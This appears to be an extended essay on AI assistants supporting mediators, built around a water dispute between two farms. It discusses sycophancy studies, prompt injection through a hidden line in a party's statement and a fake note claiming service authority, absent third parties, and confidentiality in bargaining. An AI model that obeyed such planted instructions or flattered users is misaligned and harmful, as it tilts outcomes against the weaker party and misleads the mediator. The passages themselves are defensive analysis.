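Although an assistant won't favor a club for giving it lunch, the people who choose and pay for assistants have incentives much like those in Gujarat, where auditors could gain business by being known as lenient. A mediator who buys her own assistant can drop one that keeps asking about Farm A and try another. Developers who sell to mediators may then find that the assistants that never object sell best, so biased assistants can do well even if nobody in the market wants a biased one.

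It would be better if neither the mediator nor any one farm chose the assistant alone. A mediation service could choose one for all its cases and pay for it from a small charge on each case, much like the central pool in Gujarat. Where there is no service, the farms could agree on an assistant and share the cost. If B is short of money, A could pay more, as long as this gave A no extra say.

The referees' case is also a reason to ask who hosts the assistant. Farm A might offer the mediator free use of its computer system and promise not to interfere. Even if A kept that promise, the system might come with A's maps of the river, standard contracts and list of preferred terms. Every draft would then start from A's view of the dispute, without A's lawyer having to ask. The mediator might also feel grateful to A. The standing instructions and reference material should come from the service, or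 from a text that both farms have read and accepted.

A mediation service has a commercial reason to favor a company that brings it 50 disputes a year over a farm that will only ever bring one. The checking in Gujarat avoided a similar problem because the colleges that repeated the measurements were not allowed to audit those plants themselves, so they had no work to win from them. A service could likewise have its sample of records inspected by outsiders who don't depend on it or its customers for work.

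The inspectors would have a harder job than the colleges, because a pollution reading can be checked for accuracy but no instrument can show that B should have received 48 units. They would have to look at how the assistant treated each farm, for instance whether it explained the dry-year clause to both. Paying the developer by the number of cases that settle would also be a mistake, because it would reward pressing the weaker party.

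### An assistant that agrees too readily

Even an assistant with the right owner may favour whoever is typing. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of AI models to agree with users or praise them at the expense of accuracy. Bergman's *AI and Confirmation Bias* traces it largely to training. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their opinions.

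Bergman imagines a mediator who tells an assistant that one party is being manipulative and asks how to deal with it. The assistant replies that the party seems to be acting in bad faith, and suggests limiting that party's influence and working more closely with the other side. Bergman works for a company that sells mediation software and gives no data on how often this happens. But the example shows how an honest mediator can make a proper request and still end up favoring one party with the assistant's help.

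Bergman sensibly advises mediators to ask the assistant how the other side would describe the situation. But a mediator who is sure that B is just being stubborn is unlikely to think of asking, so the assistant should offer B's likely view unprompted. In reply to the request for three ways to persuade B, it could begin by saying that B may be worried about dry years, and suggest that she ask B.

Sycophancy can also affect the parties. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) tested an AI system that talks to one party in private before a mediation. In the first study, 38 students prepared for an imaginary dispute with two roommates about chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty spent 8–10 minutes with the AI, and 18 spent the same time with a professional human mediator. Trust in the mediator rose by a similar amount in both groups.

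The AI, however, affirmed what the students said in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. Before and after the conversation, the students rated how important each of the three issues was to them on a five-point scale. The average rating rose by 0.20 among those who had talked to the AI and fell by 0.36 among those who had talked to a person. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as a sign that the AI's users became more entrenched while the others became more flexible.

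With groups this small, the difference could be due to chance, and a student who cares more about quiet hours may still be willing to compromise. The system also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. The result does fit earlier research that Bergen and Kraus cite, which suggests too much validation can make people less willing to repair a conflict.

The farms could lose their deal in a similar way. If a friendly assistant encouraged each farm to hold out for eight units more than its limit, they would need 53 and 48 units. That adds up to 101, and the river has only 100, so no division of the water would satisfy both. The assistant would have been impartial, since it flattered both farms equally, but both would be worse off.

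In the study, a second module, which Bergen and Kraus call a critic, reviewed each of the AI's messages before the student saw it, but it rejected only 2.6% of them. Most of the affirming messages were harmless on their own, but there were too many of them. An assistant's bias towards a party can build up in the same way, so a service that wants to catch it should review whole cases as well as single messages.

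In their second study, with 22 new students, Bergen and Kraus instructed the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask questions such as what the student would do if a roommate saw things completely differently. They also made the critic stricter. The share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human mediators' rate. The students still became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose by a statistically significant amount. People may like an assistant less when it pushes back, or the sample of 22 may have been too small to detect a real increase. The paper doesn't report whether the new instructions made the students more flexible, the result a mediator would most want to know.

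A mediation service could easily try these changes, but it would need to watch how they affect each party. B's owner has no lawyer and tends to ramble, so an assistant that challenges every vague answer would challenge B far more often than A. Some of those challenges would help B prepare, but B could easily feel that the assistant was on A's side.

### When a party does the steering

Parties can take advantage of an agreeable assistant. If the farms talk to it directly, A's lawyer might praise its fairness, thank it for "recognizing" that B has been taking too much water, and then ask it to put that in the summary. A sycophantic model may go along with this even though it never reached that conclusion. The assistant should record the statement as A's claim, in the same terms it would use for a claim by B. It may also help to summarize each farm's account separately before combining them,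 so that the more charming party doesn't set the tone for both.

A party can also put instructions to the assistant in a document. A's position statement might contain a line, in print too small or faint for a person to notice, telling any AI system that reads it to describe A's case as the stronger one. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The mediator expects A's statement to be one-sided and can allow for ordinary advocacy, but not for an instruction she doesn't see.

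Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions inside a document as information, not commands. In a mediation, this means the assistant should summarize A's statement as if the line were absent and tell the mediator about the line. The objections to reporting the mediator are much weaker here, because the mediator is the person the assistant works for, she gave it the document to read, and she can look at the line herself.

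The assistant should tell the mediator what the hidden line says and where it is, without accusing anyone. A's lawyer may have reused a file without knowing what was in it, or someone else may have added the line to make A look bad. The assistant also shouldn't punish A by giving its evidence less weight, because a hidden sentence doesn't make ten years of gauge readings any less accurate. The mediator can decide whether to raise the line with A, tell B or ask for a clean copy.

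A planted instruction can look responsible. For example, a note in A's papers might claim to come from the mediation service and ask the assistant to leave out "unproven allegations about water use". Askell and colleagues say that Claude can be less wary of unverified instructions that ask it to be more cautious, since it would usually be willing to follow them whoever wrote them. That is reasonable for a request to avoid swearing, but it can do serious harm in a dispute. Here, leaving out the allegations would remove B's main complaint from the summary. If following an unverified request for caution would help one side, an assistant working for a mediator should be as suspicious of it as of any other unverified request.

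## Whether the assistant should speak for absent parties

The draft agreement between the farms would give Farm A 57 units of water a day and Farm B 43. That is the whole river, so the village downstream would get nothing, and neither farm has much reason to mention this. Suppose the assistant has read a water report among the mediator's papers that puts the village's need at 10 units.

The assistant could *tell* the mediator that the draft leaves the village short. It could *give weight* to the village's need in a proposal, for example by dividing 90 units between the farms instead of 100. Or it could *argue* for the village by making its case and pressing the farms to accept it. Telling leaves the decision with the mediator and the farms. Giving weight changes the figures they see, and arguing puts the assistant on the village's side. Someone can support telling and oppose the other two,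 but the best-known debate on the subject did not distinguish the three at first.

### Susskind and Stulberg

In 1981 American mediators were just starting to handle disputes over dams, power stations and land. They took most of their ideas from labor mediation, where a union and an employer are both at the table and usually nobody asks who is missing. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, argued that those ideas did not fit. Lawrence Susskind taught urban planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his argument goes roughly like this:

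1. Environmental agreements affect people who took no part in them, sometimes permanently.
2. Many of those people can't represent themselves, because they are hard to organize or not yet born.
3. Parties who look after their own interests can reach an agreement that pleases them all and harms everyone else.
4. The parties' satisfaction is therefore not enough to show that a mediation succeeded.
5. Environmental mediators help to shape these agreements, and almost nobody can hold them to account.
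6. They should therefore accept responsibility for seeing that absent people's interests are "adequately represented and protected".

In one of Susskind's cases, also about water, a congressman named Wirth mediated a dispute over the Foothills project, a planned dam near Denver. Local environmental groups joined the talks only after the main parties had settled the basic points. The city's water users and ratepayers never got to choose anyone to speak for them, although Susskind thought the agreement might one day leave residents with severe shortages.

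Joseph Stulberg, a legal scholar who had mediated labor disputes, replied in the same volume. Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, made two main arguments. One is about trust:

1. Parties tell a mediator their priorities and the trade-offs they would accept because the mediator keeps confidences, has no preferred outcome and can't insist on one.
2. A mediator who is responsible for protecting outsiders does have an outcome to secure.
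3. The parties will therefore be as guarded with that mediator as they are with each other, and the mediator will be less able to help them.

The other is about authority:

1. The parties accept a mediator to help them find terms that are acceptable to them.
2. It may be desirable for someone to protect outsiders, but that does not make it the mediator's job.
3. A mediator who blocks or reshapes a deal for the sake of outsiders is therefore using a power that nobody granted.

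Stulberg added that a mediator "cannot deal with absent parties" anyway, because the mediator doesn't know who they all are, what they would have said or what matters most to them. He thought that if mediation is bad at securing the public interest, people should use another procedure for such disputes.

The argument about trust depends on a claim about how people behave, which Stulberg supported with reasons but no data. The claim is plausible in the farms' case. Farm A has told the mediator in private that it could manage with 45 units. If she then announced that she had a duty to find water for the village, A would realize that it had just told her where she might get it. Susskind admitted that mediators who intervene forcefully might lose the appearance of neutrality and the trust of the parties, but he thought intervention was worth that risk.

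The argument about authority gives the mediator a reason not to impose terms that protect the village, but she needs no special power to mention that the village exists. Stulberg's own mediator presses the parties to consider outsiders who could block the agreement. That helps a village only if it can afford to sue, and a village that can't seems to need the help more. But Stulberg also wanted the mediator to ask whether the parties were acting on principles they would be willing to see everybody follow. Farm A might be less willing to accept the principle "whoever is upstream may take everything" if there were another farm upstream of it. If the parties listened and still wanted an agreement that the mediator thought was wrong, she could withdraw.

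The two men debated the question again at Marquette University in 2011, with the mediator Bernard Mayer. In *Core Values of Dispute Resolution* (Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues, 2012), the edited transcript, Susskind says he never meant that a mediator should speak for a missing group. He would ask the parties whether that group should see a draft before they signed, or offer to show the draft to its members and bring back their reactions.

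Stulberg tested this with the case of a 14-year-old who doesn't want to take part in her parents' divorce mediation. Susskind said he would suggest a guardian ad litem, a person appointed to represent a child's interests. Stulberg asked what he would do if the mother replied that she knew exactly how her daughter felt. Susskind answered that if both parents said so, he would have done his duty by raising the issue, and the only other thing he could do was leave.

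By this point they disagreed about much less. Neither wanted the mediator to argue for absent parties, and Susskind's questions are similar to those Stulberg had allowed in 1981. They still differed over whether the mediator is responsible for the result. Susskind wanted outcomes to be fair, efficient, stable and "wise", and Stulberg rejected the last of these because applying it means judging the content of the deal. He pointed to wage talks between General Motors and the car workers' union, which affect many people outside the talks. He thought this gave a mediator no duty to represent those people or ensure their interests were protected. The Kluwer Mediation Blog (2018) quotes Susskind himself calling neutrality "central to the value we add" and worrying that colleagues upset by American politics are ready to risk it.

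Mayer disagreed with both of them, and said on the panel that most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designs the process. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality*, Mayer (2012) argues that mediators cannot guarantee a fair outcome but always influence it somehow. In environmental cases, for example, a steering committee often decides who should take part before the talks begin. This approach suits an AI assistant rather well, because a mediation service could have it ask both farms at the outset who else depends on the river. Then nobody would have to bring up the village later, at an awkward moment.

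### Children, investors and readers

How far the assistant should go also depends on why the principal's role exists. Family mediators have duties toward children that a mediator in a business dispute does not have toward outsiders. The 2000 family mediation standards say that the mediator shall assist the parents "in determining how to promote the best interests of children". So the parents decide, but the mediator can't let them ignore the question. An assistant drafting a parenting schedule should therefore point out, without being asked, that the plan gives an eight-year-old a 90-minute journey to school every Thursday, but it shouldn't redesign the schedule around its own view of what is good for children.

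*Must a Mediator Be Neutral?* (Stulberg, 2012) sets a similar limit. In his example, a mediator insists that a husband pay at least the child support set by official guidelines. The mediator may be impartial, since any other husband would hear the same thing, but is not neutral about the outcome. Stulberg would let the mediator ask the husband why the guidelines shouldn't apply to him, but not insist that they do. This restraint is easier to accept in a divorce than on the river, because American courts generally review what parents agree about their children. If no court or regulator will review the farms' agreement, the mediator's question may be the only protection the village gets.

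Auditors are in nearly the opposite position, because they write their reports largely for people who are absent. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the tax authorities wanted an audit firm's working papers on an oil company's possible tax debts, and the firm argued that the papers should be confidential, like a lawyer's. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a lawyer is the client's advocate, whereas an independent auditor is a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public. An auditor's assistant should therefore give full weight to what investors need to know, and it doesn't need the managers' permission to do so.

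Even so, the auditor serves investors by reporting accurately and does not take their side in everything. If shareholders want a bigger dividend and managers want to keep the cash, the auditor should not argue for the dividend.

A platform moderator usually hears only from the person who wrote a post and the person who complained about it. Suppose a restaurant complains about a post saying that its oysters made several customers ill. Thousands of readers may be deciding where to eat, and none of them has contacted the moderator. The platform's rules on false claims and public health already cover those readers' interests, so the assistant can apply them without inventing a duty of its own. But a reader who never sees a deleted warning can't appeal its removal, so an assistant that learned only from complaints and appeals would tend to remove too much. It could correct for this by noting who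 would lose information if the post came down.

Arbitrators have the least freedom here. An arbitrator who gave the village 10 units because that seemed decent might go beyond the questions the parties submitted, and a court could then set aside the award. But if the governing law protects downstream users, the village's need is relevant to those questions. The assistant should point out such a law even if neither farm has cited it, so that the arbitrator can ask both farms about it before deciding.

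### The village's ten units

In the mediation, a deal that protects the village is possible. Farm A's limit is 45 units and Farm B's is 40, which leaves 5 to spare even if 10 stay in the river.

The assistant should briefly tell the mediator that the draft leaves the village nothing, that the village needs 10 units according to the report, and that the farms' limits leave room for that. She may know something the assistant doesn't, for instance that the village switched to a well last year. If she doesn't, she can raise the village's need with both farms together.

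She has to be careful how she raises the village's needs. If she told the farms that a deal sparing the village was possible, each could work out something about the other's limit. For example, Farm A, which needs 45 of the 90 units, could infer that B would accept 45 or less. It would be safer to ask both farms what they would do if 10 units had to stay in the river.

The farms may say the village is not their problem. The mediator could then suggest showing the draft to the village council before anyone signs, or she could withdraw. The assistant shouldn't write to the council itself, because the draft is confidential and the reasons it shouldn't report a mediator on its own initiative apply here too.

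Giving weight to the village is harder, because someone has to choose how much water to leave for it. Suppose the mediator asks for a proposal at the midpoint of what both farms would accept. That gives A 52.5 units if the farms share all 100, but only 47.5 if they share 90. If the assistant used either total without saying so, its proposal would include a decision that neither the mediator nor the farms had made, though fewer people would notice if it used 100. The assistant should give both proposals and say which one leaves water for the village. If a river authority had appointed the mediator on condition that 10 units stay in the river, the assistant should start from 90, because that condition would already have settled the question.

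Arguing for the village can be acceptable when the mediator asks for it. She might want a page with the village's best case, so that the farms can see what a court or a newspaper might say. This is much like asking for hard questions to test a party's expectations, as long as both farms see the page and know who wrote it.

Now suppose the river carries only 90 units in a dry year. The farms still need 85 between them, so they can leave at most 5 for the village, half of what it needs. No deal that both farms would accept fully protects the village.

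The assistant should still tell the mediator, and telling her matters more now because she can't solve the problem by adjusting the split. But requiring every proposal to protect the village would now prevent any agreement, and the village might not benefit. If there is no deal and the farms keep pumping as they please, the village could end up with nothing, whereas a deal could leave it 5 units. Susskind also noted that a failure to agree can harm outsiders more than it harms the parties.

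The limits may also change. A farm's limit depends partly on what it expects to happen without a deal, and A might accept less than 45 units if it learned that the village had a good legal claim. The county might pay B to leave a field unplanted in dry summers. Neither is likely to happen while the village is left out of the discussion, so the lack of a deal is a good reason to include it.

The answer can also depend on the stakes. If the 10 units were the village's only drinking water, an agreement to take them could do serious harm, and Claude might decline to draft it at all under its developers' rules on harm to third parties.

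### AI stand-ins for people who are not there

When the village can't attend, or the farms don't want it to, someone may suggest that the assistant speak for the village. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested something similar at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should cut its carbon emissions. The students had volunteered and were already keen on the subject, so many views were missing.

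The tool transcribed each small group's conversation and invented three people whom the group's decisions might affect, each with an occupation, an income, political leanings and a life story. The students picked one and read that person's objections and what the group had overlooked. They could also have the tool write a question from that person for a panel of experts. Small business owners and the university's facilities staff came up often.

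The students gave the tool an average of 6.16, apparently on a seven-point scale, for prompting discussion of missing perspectives. At least two groups then recommended questions for the panel about what green policies would cost small businesses. The tool's own questions scored lower, at 5.42, and some students found them too general. After the session the students also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions, so Fulay and Roy do not credit the tool with the change.

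One student warned that the tool could become a "poor substitute" for bringing in people with different views. The facilities staff, for example, worked on the same campus, so somebody could have walked over and asked them.

The study shows that a stand-in can start a useful conversation. It doesn't show that real shop owners would have said what the invented ones did, because nobody asked them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares language models' survey answers with those of real people. The researchers gave four models the age, sex, education and similar details of real respondents, and asked the models to answer as those people would. The questions came from a survey of American attitudes and another of values in 63 countries.

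For comparison, Chen and colleagues used a simple lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with the same details. No model did better than the table on the American questions, and the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on the international ones.

The models also stereotyped people. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one, so waiting for better models may not help. However, Chen and colleagues gave the models only a few demographic facts about each person.

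The evidence is mixed on whether more detail about a person helps a model simulate them. Fulay and Roy cite work in which it did. *Necessary for What?* (2026) cites a study of "digital twins", simulations of particular people, in which twins built from hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins built from demographics alone. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) describes earlier findings that models make the members of a group sound too much alike. It also mentions a Korean study whose simulations of people in long interviews partly reproduced their opinions, but not their personal experiences.

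These faults are damaging for the village. A stand-in would probably say that the village needs water and resents the farms, which the mediator could have guessed. The real village may include an angler who cares only about the spring, a laundry that uses half the supply, and a council that would trade water for a new road. Someone there may remember which well failed in the last drought. The farms need to hear things like these, and a model without information from the villagers can only make them up.

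A stand-in can also do harm by being too agreeable. If the assistant, speaking as the village, said that 6 units would be enough, the farmers might feel they had consulted the village and settled the matter. A stand-in should therefore never accept, reject or bargain over terms. It can raise questions for someone to put to the real village, but it could do that just as well without a name and a life story. The student who criticized the tool similarly suggested that it simply "bring up missing points".

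Some absent people can't be consulted. In Boston Review, Susskind listed as an open question whether fairness requires proxies for interests such as those of future generations. An AI proxy for future generations would be especially hard to judge, because nobody exists whose answers could show it to be wrong. A forecast of the river's level in 30 years would probably help the farms more than a statement written on behalf of an imagined descendant.

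### Whether naming an absent party takes a side

Even mentioning absent parties can favor one side, because their interests often align with those of a party who is present. Whoever chooses which absent people to mention can therefore help that party while appearing only to be thorough.

A true statement about the village can favor either farm, depending on when somebody makes it. If 10 units must stay in the river, A can have at most 50, so it has to give up at least 7 of its 57 units in the draft. B can't go below 40, so it gives up at most 3 of its 43. Mentioning the village now therefore hurts A much more than B. If the draft had been an equal split, B would have had to give up at least 5 units and A at most 5.

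Other absent people are affected too. A's seasonal workers may lose their jobs if A plants less, and a food bank gets B's surplus vegetables. An assistant that mentioned the village but left out the workers would make A's position look more selfish than it is.

But silence also favors someone, so the assistant can't escape the objection by keeping quiet. If it mentions nobody, the farms divide the whole river and leave no water for the village. It needs a way of choosing whom to mention that doesn't depend on which farm benefits.

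The assistant could apply the same test to every absent party, asking whether the agreement itself would cause them a substantial loss, whether the papers contain evidence of that loss, and whether nobody at the table is likely to raise it. The village clearly passes. The workers are a less clear case, because A wants water partly for the fields they work in and will probably mention them. But A could replace them with machines and keep the water, so its interests differ from theirs. The assistant would do better to include them than to assume that A speaks for them. It should still keep the list short, since a mediator given the names of 40 affected groups would probably read none of them.

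Timing matters as much as the test. If the assistant raises absent parties before either farm has made an offer, neither it nor the mediator can know whom the information will hurt. Both farms can then see the list, add to it and dispute it. If the village comes up only after the draft exists, the assistant should still mention it and tell the mediator that A would bear most of the burden. She might then reopen the whole division instead of asking A to give up the water.

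This still requires judgement. People can disagree about what counts as a substantial loss, and Gert is still right that there is no impartial method for choosing the group toward which to be impartial. That is a good reason for the assistant to offer its list as a suggestion and leave the choice to the mediator and the farms. It is a weaker reason for saying nothing, because the farms can correct any mistakes in the list, but the village has no chance to object if it never hears of the agreement.

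## Handling what each side says in confidence

Even mentioning the village can reveal something about each farm's limit. Much of what an assistant writes for a mediator carries the same risk, because its most useful work draws on secrets it must not pass on.

### What private sessions make possible

When the farms are in the same room, both have a reason to exaggerate. If A demands 65 units and B demands 50, the total is 115, and they may well conclude that no deal is possible. An assistant with notes from both private sessions knows the farms' real limits and can see that they allow a deal.

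Private sessions can also show that the farms want different things. If A needs water most in June and B needs it most in August, A could take 65 units in June and 35 in August, leaving the rest to B. Each farm would still average 50 units, but would get more water when its crops need it most. B may not want to mention its August need in front of A, because A could then demand a high price for giving up water that month.

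Jerome (2017) writes in *The case for private caucus* that parties often find it easier to discuss some issues, or to admit flexibility, when the other side isn't there. Critics reply that private sessions keep the parties in the dark about each other's interests and give the mediator full control over the flow of information. An assistant that combines the notes from both sides' sessions adds to that control, since neither side can check how it interpreted them.

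People may also be less fair in private. In *The Role of Caucusing in Community Mediation*, Welton, Pruitt and McGuillicuddy (1988) expected parties to be less defensive and more willing to suggest solutions in private sessions, but also more willing to attack the other side. B can't answer an accusation it never hears, so the assistant should be even more careful here to record what A says about B only as A's claim.

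Sometimes a party wants the mediator to pass something on. Ayres and Nalebuff (1997), in *Common Knowledge As A Barrier To Negotiation*, point out that a true statement about what will happen without a deal can sound like a threat or an insult. Party A might want party B to know that A can afford two years in court, but not want to say so directly. The mediator can tell B privately, as long as A has agreed.

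### How a proposal gives a secret away

The code of the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution forbids mediators to convey anything from a private session "directly or indirectly" without the consent of the person who disclosed it. A proposal can easily convey such information indirectly.

Suppose the assistant always proposes the midpoint of the zone of agreement, and the farms know this. The midpoint is halfway between A's limit of 45 and the 60 units that B would let A have at most, which is 52.5. A knows its own limit and can see the proposal, so it can calculate the most B would let it have as 2 × 52.5 − 45 = 60. A now knows, without being told, that B needs only 40 units. B can work out in the same way that A needs only 45, but A's lawyer is more likely to do the arithmetic. A could then turn down 52.5 and hold out for 59.

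Rounding helps a little. If the assistant rounded the midpoint to the nearest 10, it would propose 50, and A could infer only that B's limit is between 35 and 55. But a rounded number can fall outside the zone. If A needed 52 units and B needed 43, the midpoint would be 54.5, and the assistant would propose 50, which A would have to refuse.

The assistant could instead propose an equal split regardless of what the farms had told it. That would reveal nothing about their limits, but it would fail whenever one farm needed more than half the river. If the assistant proposed an equal split only after checking that both farms could accept it, farm A would learn that farm B can accept half.

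A mediator's answers can together reveal a party's limit even if each one reveals little. Suppose A thinks B's limit is somewhere in a range of 40 units, and A's lawyer keeps asking the mediator whether B would accept a particular figure. Each yes or no can halve the range, so five answers could narrow it to 1.25 units. The assistant should therefore track what each farm could infer from all the messages together, and warn the mediator before the next message gives a limit away.

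In *Settlement Escrows*, Miller and Gertner (1994) proposed a way to make such leaks less harmful. Each side of a lawsuit secretly gives an offer to a go-between. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, the case settles at the midpoint. Otherwise the go-between reveals nothing, not even whether anyone has made an offer. After a settlement, each side can still work out the other's figure, but by then it is too late to exploit it.

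Silence can also reveal a side's position. If B secretly offered to let A have 55 units and heard nothing, B might guess that A was asking for more than 55. Miller and Gertner acknowledge that their scheme reduces such inferences but doesn't eliminate them, and they tested it only in a mathematical model. The farms could try it with an assistant as the go-between, but they would have to agree in advance to be bound by the midpoint, giving up their usual freedom to reject a mediator's proposal.

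Asking for consent is simpler. Standards published by the South Carolina Courts advise mediators to discuss the confidentiality of private sessions before holding them. The mediator could ask each farm whether she may use its limit to calculate a proposal, and explain that the other farm might be able to work out that limit from the proposal. A farm that refused could still tell her which terms it cares about most.

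The farms should also know where their words will be stored. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, warns that conversations with these models lack the legal protection given to those with some professionals, so a court could order someone to hand them over. Many places protect what people say in mediation, but a farm's lawyer would want to know whether that protection covers a copy on the developer's servers.

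### Why the farms may not tell the truth

The midpoint rule also rewards lying. If A claimed to need 55 units instead of 45, the zone would seem to run from 55 to 60, and the assistant would propose 57.5. A would gain five units of water by exaggerating its needs by ten. If B also exaggerated by ten and claimed to need 50, the two claims would add up to 105. The assistant would report that no deal was possible, even though the farms have 15 units to spare.

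If only one farm exaggerates, the midpoint rule can move water to it from the honest farm, even if the assistant applies the rule with perfect impartiality. *Private Caucuses with Mediators* (Ware, 2015) describes the practice of a mediator, Lisa Klerman, whose parties always had lawyers. B has no lawyer to tell it what to hold back, and might simply answer the question.

If the assistant tried to correct for this by discounting claims that seemed inflated, it could treat A's real need for 55 units as 45 and propose a share that A would have to refuse. It would also have to judge who was lying, perhaps from little more than how each farm writes.

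### What no procedure can achieve

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem has no complete solution. They studied a seller and a buyer who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other. The farms' dispute has the same mathematical form, with A's share of the water as the price. A is like a seller who won't go below 45, and B is like a buyer who won't go above 60.

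In plain words, if neither side can be sure that a deal is possible, no procedure can simultaneously make honesty the best policy for both sides, reach a deal whenever one is possible, and give each side a reason to take part, unless an outsider puts in money. The theorem covers even procedures that nobody has invented yet, because for any set of bargaining rules, a go-between could get the same result by asking both sides for their limits and playing each side's best strategy on its behalf. A more intelligent assistant therefore can't escape the problem if everything it knows about the limits comes from the farms.

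Suppose each farm knows only that the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70 units. The assistant asks for both limits and imposes the midpoint if the claims leave room for a deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the strategies that self-interested players would settle on in this game, which Chatterjee and Samuelson had analyzed earlier. Under those strategies, A, which needs 45 units, would claim to need 50, and B, which needs 40, would claim about 46.7. A would end up with about 51.7 units, and the exaggeration would do little damage.

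Now suppose A really needs 52 units. It would claim about 54.7, and the two claims would total slightly more than 100, so the farms would get no deal even though they need only 92 units between them.

With these strategies, the farms would miss every deal that left fewer than 10 units to spare, which is about 44% of all possible deals. These are the least valuable deals, so the farms would still get about 84% of the total benefit available. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other voluntary procedure does better on average in this example. To make honesty worthwhile and save every deal, an outsider would have to contribute the equivalent of at least 6.7 units of water.

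Some of the theorem's assumptions can fail in helpful ways. If everybody knew that neither farm could need more than 50 units, the assistant could propose an equal split without asking about limits, and nobody would have a reason to lie. Crop records or pump meter readings could also expose an inflated claim, and real people may be more honest than the theorem assumes.

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) reports an experiment that gives some support to that last hope, though the results are not very reassuring. Pairs of people negotiated over a resource. Each person was either strong or weak, and only they knew which. If they fought, the resource shrank and a strong player facing a weak one took all that was left. Some pairs sent messages about their strength to each other. Others sent them in confidence to a computer, which followed the program that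 theory identified as best and either recommended a division or refused to mediate.

That program sometimes refused to mediate after a player claimed to be strong, so that weak players had less reason to bluff. Under some conditions it also recommended the same split whether a player's opponent was strong or weak, so that a strong player couldn't identify a weak opponent and decide to fight.

Players were significantly more honest with the computer than with each other, and in particular more willing to admit weakness. But they did not reach peaceful agreements more often. Casella and colleagues explain that even small departures from the truth can undo the benefit of the computer's vagueness. The players also lost little by departing from the best strategy, so they had little reason to correct themselves.

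Casella and colleagues also describe Fey and Ramsay's earlier finding that a mediator of this kind can't improve on direct talks when each side's secret is its own cost of fighting. The farms' limits seem closer to that kind of secret than to military strength, so an assistant that gets the farms to speak more frankly might not help them reach more deals.

### Asking again after a first deal

It may be better to ask for secrets after the two sides have reached a deal. In 1985, Howard Raiffa suggested that two sides first make a deal on their own, then let a neutral outsider look for one that both prefer. Yang and Nyarko tested this with an AI as the outsider in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026). They call the AI an "information fiduciary" because it owes both sides a duty of confidence.

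In one experiment, 344 people recruited online negotiated in pairs over a web domain. One person played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a small-business owner who wanted it. In the control group, the pair's agreement was final. In the other group, an AI system built on GPT-4.1 read the negotiation and the agreement, then interviewed each side privately for three minutes. It then drafted a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it.

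Of the 75 pairs that reached this stage and finished the study, 65 (87%) adopted the revised deal. In nine others, only one side accepted it. People in the AI group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group. They also rated the agreement's fairness 0.71 points higher than the control group did.

The AI kept the price the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and lowered it in the other two. It added terms that most pairs had never discussed, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Every AI proposal contained terms besides price, but only 12 of these pairs had included any in their own agreement.

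Earlier software did much worse. Yang and Nyarko describe a study of 163 pairs whose deals could have been improved, in which only 21 pairs ended up with a better deal. That software relied on preferences people had entered before the negotiation, and pairs had to reopen talks to use its suggestions. The newer system asked people what they currently wanted and wrote the revised deal for them.

People have less reason to hide things after a first deal because the other side can do less with what it learns. A buyer who urgently needs a domain name won't say so while the price is open, since the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, the seller can't raise it without the buyer's consent, so the buyer can mention the deadline. The seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

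The same approach could work on the river. Suppose the farms have signed a deal for 52 and 48 units, and B has a storage pond it didn't mention before the signing, when A could have argued that a farm with a pond needs less water. Now B can tell the assistant about the pond, and the assistant can suggest that B store water in wet weeks and release some to A in dry ones, in return for a slightly larger share.

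There is some evidence that people behave this way. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment in which suppliers knew which project location a buyer would like best. When that location was also the cheapest for the suppliers, only 42% recommended it before the auction that set the price, while 94% of the winners recommended it afterwards.

But a first deal doesn't remove every reason to lie. B could exaggerate the cost of running the pond to get more in return. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the impossibility disappears if something outside the bargaining fixes the price, but returns when the sides trade several units or several kinds of goods. The farms are also neighbors, so what B reveals this year could hurt it when the contract comes up for renewal. And the method can't help farms whose bluffing has prevented a first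 deal.

Yang and Nyarko did not measure whether people lied to the AI or whether its proposals revealed secrets. They also told participants that partners weren't competing with each other for the bonus, which probably made it easier to be open. The AI group knew before negotiating that an AI would look for improvements afterwards, which may have changed how they bargained.

The rise in satisfaction is hard to interpret too. The control group had no interview, so some of the difference may come from the attention people received, or from an AI offering them what the instructions called "win-win improvements". Yang and Nyarko acknowledge this and suggest giving a comparison group some other conversation after the deal. They also measured only reported satisfaction and did not measure what the new terms were worth to participants.

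The unchanged prices are encouraging for a mediator, because an assistant that improves only the other terms doesn't have to favor either farm on the question that divides them. But they also mean that we can learn little from the study about how an assistant should handle the 15 units between the farms' limits.

### When the mediator already knows what both sides want

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), the mediators could see how many points out of 100 each side had given to each issue. The experiment therefore tested how well a mediator uses knowledge of each side's preferences, not whether it can obtain that knowledge honestly.

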